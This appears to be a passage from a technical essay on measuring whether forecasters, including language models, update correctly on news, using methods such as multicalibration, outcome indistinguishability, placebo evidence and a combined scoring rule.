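Constructed evidence is easy to produce, but a forecaster can easily recognise it. A model given the sentence "this test is right 80% of the time" can apply Bayes' rule to it and still ignore ordinary news. A more realistic evaluation uses real questions that resolved after the model's training ended, so that the evaluator knows the answers but they weren't in the training data. For each question, the evaluator uses a random draw to write a tip that points to the true answer with probability 0.8. The tip has a likelihood ratio of 4 regardless of what other information the model has. Instead of stating the 80%, the evaluator can list the source's earlier tips and leave the model to estimate its reliability. But real news rarely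 comes with a track record, so a good result still doesn't show that a model can judge how much a newspaper article matters.

### Forecasts recorded before the news

A forecaster can also supply the denominator by saying in advance how each possible piece of news would change its forecast. Someone at 0.5 who plans to go to 0.8 after a yes signal and 0.2 after a no has declared a likelihood ratio of 4. If the signal is yes and they stop at 0.65, they have moved less than they said they would, and the evaluator can see this before the question resolves. *BASIL* (2025) applies a similar test to language models. It asks a model for its forecast before and after some evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. It then compares the second forecast with the one Bayes' rule gives.

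People are worse at judging hypothetical news than real news. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) asked participants which of two bags a coloured ball came from. One group saw the ball before answering. A second group said in advance what they would conclude if the ball were one particular colour, and a third did so for both colours. Compared with seeing the ball, imagining one colour increased the average error by more than half, and imagining both increased it by a third. Participants who imagined a ball also tended to move their forecasts less.

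A good forecaster looks erratic if they plan to update less than they should. Someone who plans to go to 0.7 after a yes signal, but correctly goes to 0.8, gets a response ratio of 1.6 against their own plan. Aina and colleagues found that asking about both colours together removed the extra error when the colours were equally informative, as the signals are in the two-signal example. It didn't help when one colour was more informative, which is the usual case with news.

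Language models may have the opposite problem. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a set of psychology experiments with GPT-4o and a Claude model. In one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. A ratio is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to seeing the evidence if the claim is false. A score that used an infinite ratio as its benchmark would count any forecast below 100% as an underreaction.

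The easiest way to cheat is to declare in advance that no news would matter. A forecaster that plans to stay at 0.5 after either signal, as the coins forecaster does, has declared a likelihood ratio of 1, so it follows its plan by not moving. An evaluator can discourage this by also scoring the plan for the signal that arrives as an ordinary forecast. A plan of 0.5 then gets a penalty of 0.25, while the correct plan gets 0.16. This scoring requires the question to resolve, and the method works only for news that someone thought of in advance.

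### A crowd or a market

A human crowd or a betting market can show how far real news should move a forecast. Yuan and colleagues used the crowd as their reference instead of the outcome because the outcome doesn't show what the right forecast was at an earlier date. If an event with a 10% chance happens, the forecaster who said 10% made no mistake. Yuan and colleagues used only questions with at least 100 forecasts, and they counted very small changes as no change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) similarly uses market prices to approximate the unknown true probabilities when it doesn't use outcomes.

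However, market prices can also be wrong. In over 5 million bets on more than 20,000 sporting events, Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern as in option prices: prices moved too much when there was little to learn and too little when there was a lot. A perfect forecaster compared with such a market would seem to underreact to weak news and overreact to strong news.

Matching a market's move to a piece of news is also hard, because traders may have known the news already. Crosier found that when the US National Weather Service's statistical blend revised a temperature forecast by a typical 0.43°F, the betting market moved by only 0.016°F. In Chicago, a revision of 1°F came with a market move of 0.011°F in the 45 minutes before publication and 0.007°F afterwards. These revisions contained little that was new to traders, but someone who had been relying on the old official forecast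 should have changed their mind. An evaluator who took the market's reaction as the right one would wrongly conclude that the revisions contained almost no information.

A forecaster can game this standard by copying the price. Yang and colleagues tested models that could see market prices, and most of them generally followed the prices closely. A model that copied the price exactly would get a perfect response ratio without reading any news. An evaluator can leave the price out of the prompt, but a model with web search may find it anyway. Few people trade on long-range questions, which creates a different problem. If the price of a question about 2040 hardly ever moves, a constant forecaster will match it.

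### Outcomes grouped by evidence

The oldest way to measure under-updating uses outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fitted a line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. An efficient forecaster has a slope of 1. The sluggish forecaster has a slope of 2, because its forecasts after the first signal differ by 0.3 (0.65 and 0.35) while the outcome rates differ by 0.6 (0.8 and 0.2). In Mincer and Zarnowitz's data on the US economy from 1953 to 1963, all nine slopes were between 0.6 and 0.97, which suggests the forecasts were slightly too spread out.

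This method fails for the constant forecaster because fitting a line requires forecasts that vary. Grouping questions by the available evidence instead of by the forecast solves this problem. The constant forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of the 500 questions with a yes signal, but 400 of them end in yes. The odds on yes are 4 to 1 in this group and 1 to 1 overall, so the signal's likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 4.

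Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed this idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to prevent algorithms from treating people unfairly. Their example is a bank that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. Like a forecaster who always reports the base rate, the bank gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability, equal to the community's average. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but the bank denies loans to the members who would have repaid.

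Their remedy is multicalibration. The evaluator lists many groups, which may overlap, and requires the predictions to be calibrated within each one, up to a small tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a method that repeatedly finds a group where the forecasts are wrong and corrects them. Suppose the list for the two-signal example has four groups, one for each answer to each signal. Starting from 0.5 everywhere, the method might first change the forecasts to 0.8 where the first signal was yes and 0.2 where it was no. Among the questions where the second signal was yes, those with a forecast of 0.8 end in yes 94% of the time and those with a forecast of 0.2 do so 50% of the time, so the method corrects both. Doing the same where the second signal was no turns the constant forecaster into the correct one, although the evaluator never listed the four combinations of signals.

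They also prove that any set of predictions has a multicalibrated version that is almost as accurate or better. If multicalibrating the predictions changes them a lot, it makes them more accurate.

The main drawback is the number of outcomes needed. For a forecaster's error to reach twice the standard error, an evaluator needs about 11 questions with a yes signal to catch the constant forecaster and about 40 to catch the sluggish one. If the signal were right only 55% of the time, catching the constant forecaster would take about 400. Checking more groups requires few extra outcomes, since the number that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But by their formula, halving the tolerance multiplies the outcomes needed by about 45.

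The evaluator must choose the groups fairly, because anyone who searches the results afterwards can find a group of questions that went badly for a good forecaster. To distinguish a lazy forecaster from a group that went badly by chance, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use only groups that the forecaster could have identified from the information it had. By this rule, an evaluator shouldn't group the badly connected forecaster's questions by the real signal, because that forecaster can't tell the real signal from a random one.

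A forecaster can game the method by learning the average for each group on the list and ignoring everything else. If the list contains only "good poll" and "bad poll", the forecaster can predict 80% after every good poll, even one with only twelve respondents. This is harder if the list is long and the evaluator keeps it secret.

### Tests that compare real and simulated outcomes

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turn the same idea into a general test. They treat a set of forecasts as a recipe for producing outcomes. For each question with a forecast of 0.8, the evaluator draws a simulated outcome that is yes with probability 0.8. If the forecasts are good, the simulated outcomes should look like the real ones. For every test A on an agreed list,

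|P(A says yes on real outcomes) − P(A says yes on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

In the two-signal example, a test could check whether the outcome agrees with the first signal. Real outcomes agree with it 80% of the time, and so do outcomes simulated from the correct forecasts. The rate falls to 65% for outcomes simulated from the sluggish forecaster's predictions and 50% for those simulated from the constant forecaster's.

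Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access for the evaluator. At the first level, the evaluator sees only the cases and their outcomes. At the second, the evaluator also sees the forecasts, and Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the tests at this level is essentially the same as multicalibration. At the third, the evaluator can ask the forecaster about cases outside the sample, and at the fourth, the evaluator can read the forecaster's code. The third level is especially useful for finding ignored evidence, because the evaluator can change a yes signal to a no in an otherwise identical question and see whether the forecast changes.

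Their work also explains when a constant forecast is the right one. Suppose half of the questions are certain to end in yes and half in no, but no feasible calculation can determine which are which. Then 50% for every question is the best forecast that anyone with limited computing power can make. So a score shouldn't penalise a forecast merely for never moving.

### Why rewarding movement fails

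The simplest way to discourage forecasters from ignoring evidence is to penalise them for every week in which their forecast stays the same. But a forecaster can avoid the penalty by making random changes of 0.001, which worsen a constant forecast's expected Brier score by only one millionth.

Rewarding forecasters for the size of their changes is worse, because it can reward random noise. Suppose the evaluator averages the Brier scores of all the forecasts in a long stream, where lower is better, then subtracts c times the average squared change. Adding an independent random error with variance σ² to each forecast worsens the average Brier score by σ². But it also adds 2σ² to the average squared change, as Augenblick and Rabin showed, so the forecaster gains whenever c is more than ½. If the evaluator measures the accuracy of only the last forecast, random changes before it don't worsen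 the Brier score, so any bonus for movement makes them worthwhile. Even a forecaster with the correct probabilities would then score better by adding noise.

A target for total movement doesn't reward unlimited noise, but the constant forecaster meets the target once the outcome arrives, and a sluggish forecaster can make up its shortfall with random changes. The response slope doesn't have this weakness, because it counts only changes in the direction of the evidence.

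### News that should change nothing

Evaluators can catch needless changes by mixing in placebo evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of 1. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues did this in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), in an experiment about a series of thefts with two suspects. Some clues named a suspect. Others described the investigation and were equally likely whoever was guilty. The researchers told participants the probabilities. A second version replaced the irrelevant clues with messages saying there was no new information. A third used coloured balls drawn from urns, with white balls as the irrelevant draws.

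| Version | How often people changed their forecast after irrelevant or no news | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Story with irrelevant clues | 76% | 14 points |
| Urns with white balls | 64% | 10 points |
| Story with "no information" messages | 62% | 5 points |

People changed their answers by an average of five points even when they knew nothing had happened. Irrelevant clues added another nine points. An evaluator who used only one kind of placebo couldn't separate the effect of irrelevant details from ordinary variation in people's answers.

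Many of the changes after irrelevant clues went to exactly 50%, even when the earlier evidence strongly favoured one suspect. In the two-signal example, someone who resets from 0.8 to 0.5 loses everything they had learned and raises their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25. An evaluator can't detect this reset if the forecast is already at 50%, so they should place some of the irrelevant news after strong evidence.

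Repeated news is another useful control, because an exact copy of an article adds nothing and so shouldn't change the forecast. Albertazzi and colleagues cite studies in which investors reacted to repeated news about companies and to statistics that only summarised published data. A similar report from another newspaper is a weaker control, since its journalists may have checked the story independently.

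Reversed news tests whether a forecaster responds to the content of the news or only to its arrival. The evaluator asks the same question twice, once with a signal pointing to yes and once with a signal pointing to no. If the two signals are equally reliable, the log-odds should move by the same amount in opposite directions. A model fails if it raises its forecast whenever an article mentions the event, or if it reacts more strongly to bad news than to good, as Zeng and Zhang's models did.

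Days without news need to be scored more carefully, because the fact that an event hasn't happened can itself be evidence. For the question with a 60% chance of yes within a year, where the event can happen at any time, a month without the event has a likelihood ratio of 0.88, so the forecast should fall from 60% to about 57%. To measure pure noise, the evaluator should therefore ask for the same forecast twice on the same day. Days without news are also useful for detecting a sluggish forecaster, because it may still be adjusting to old evidence.

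Noise also lowers the slope that He and colleagues use. Akke and colleagues correct for this by relating each change to the report before the one where the change starts, because that earlier report's error doesn't affect the change. For a simulated perfect updater with noisy reports, the correction moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002.

A constant forecaster passes all of these controls, so an evaluator has to combine them with a measure of how forecasters respond to genuine evidence.

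### A combined score

The table compares four forecasters from the two-signal example. Drift is the average change at the second signal for a forecaster who leans towards yes. Anchored movement covers both signals and the outcome. The random mover jumps to 0.8 or 0.2 at the first signal and stays there.

| Forecaster | Label-free drift (target 0) | Anchored movement (target 0.25) | Brier score after one signal |
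|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sluggish (α = 0.5) | 0.075 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Correct (Bayesian) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Random mover | 0 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Drift catches only the sluggish forecaster. Movement also catches the random mover, but it can't separate the constant forecaster from the correct one. The Brier score puts all four in the right order, so it should be the main part of any combined score. The other parts are for questions without outcomes, and one reasonable choice is

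total = B + R + N + D.

B is the average Brier score on questions that have resolved. R is the average squared distance between the forecaster's new forecast and the one Bayes' rule gives from the forecaster's own starting point and evidence of known strength. N is the average squared change after placebo evidence. D is the square of the average drift. For D, the evaluator must average the changes before squaring them, because averaging squared changes would penalise every honest response to news.

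A lower score is better on each part. The table places the placebo before the first signal, when the sluggish forecaster has no earlier signal to finish adjusting to.

| Forecaster | B | R | N | D | Total | Total without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.340 | 0.090 |
| Sluggish (α = 0.5) | 0.183 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| Correct | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
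| Random mover | 0.340 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.610 | 0.270 |

In this example, R equals the amount by which each forecaster's Brier score exceeds 0.16, the best possible score after one signal. An evaluator can therefore use evidence of known strength to measure the avoidable part of the Brier score without waiting for outcomes. R penalises the constant forecaster, N penalises the forecaster who adds jitter to look responsive, and D penalises the forecaster who uses constructed evidence correctly but reacts slowly to real news. The correct forecaster scores zero on all three, so adding them to B gives that forecaster no reason to change its forecasts.

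The combination also removes the trap in training on drift alone, which pushes any forecaster with α below 0.5 towards a constant forecast. For a forecaster that closes a fraction α of the gap, B is 0.16 + 0.09(1 − α)². If D has weight w, the slope of B + wD is

0.18(1 − α)[wα(1 − 2α) − 1].

The largest value of α(1 − 2α) is 1/8, at α = 0.25. So if w is less than 8, the slope is negative for every α below 1, and training always moves the forecaster towards using its evidence fully. Adding R to D instead of B has the same effect, because R falls by the same amount as α rises.

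On questions that never resolve, B disappears and R becomes much weaker. Nobody can write an honest tip about the outcome of a 2040 question, because nobody knows it. The evaluator can instead describe an imaginary survey with a known error rate, or use constructed evidence on other questions. But a forecaster that handles all of these tests correctly and treats all real news about 2040 as irrelevant scores zero on R, N and D.

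R, N and D also measure only changes, so they don't directly penalise a bad starting point. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% on many questions for which 60% would be right. If it responds correctly to real signals like those in the two-signal example, its average forecast rises to about 10% after one signal, and D will eventually reveal the error. If it ignores the signals, its forecast stays at 5% and no drift appears.

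An evaluator can ask such a forecaster to state in advance which events before 2030 would change its 2040 forecast, and by how much. If it says none would, experts and rival forecasters can argue that it is wrong, but its own forecasts will be consistent with that answer.
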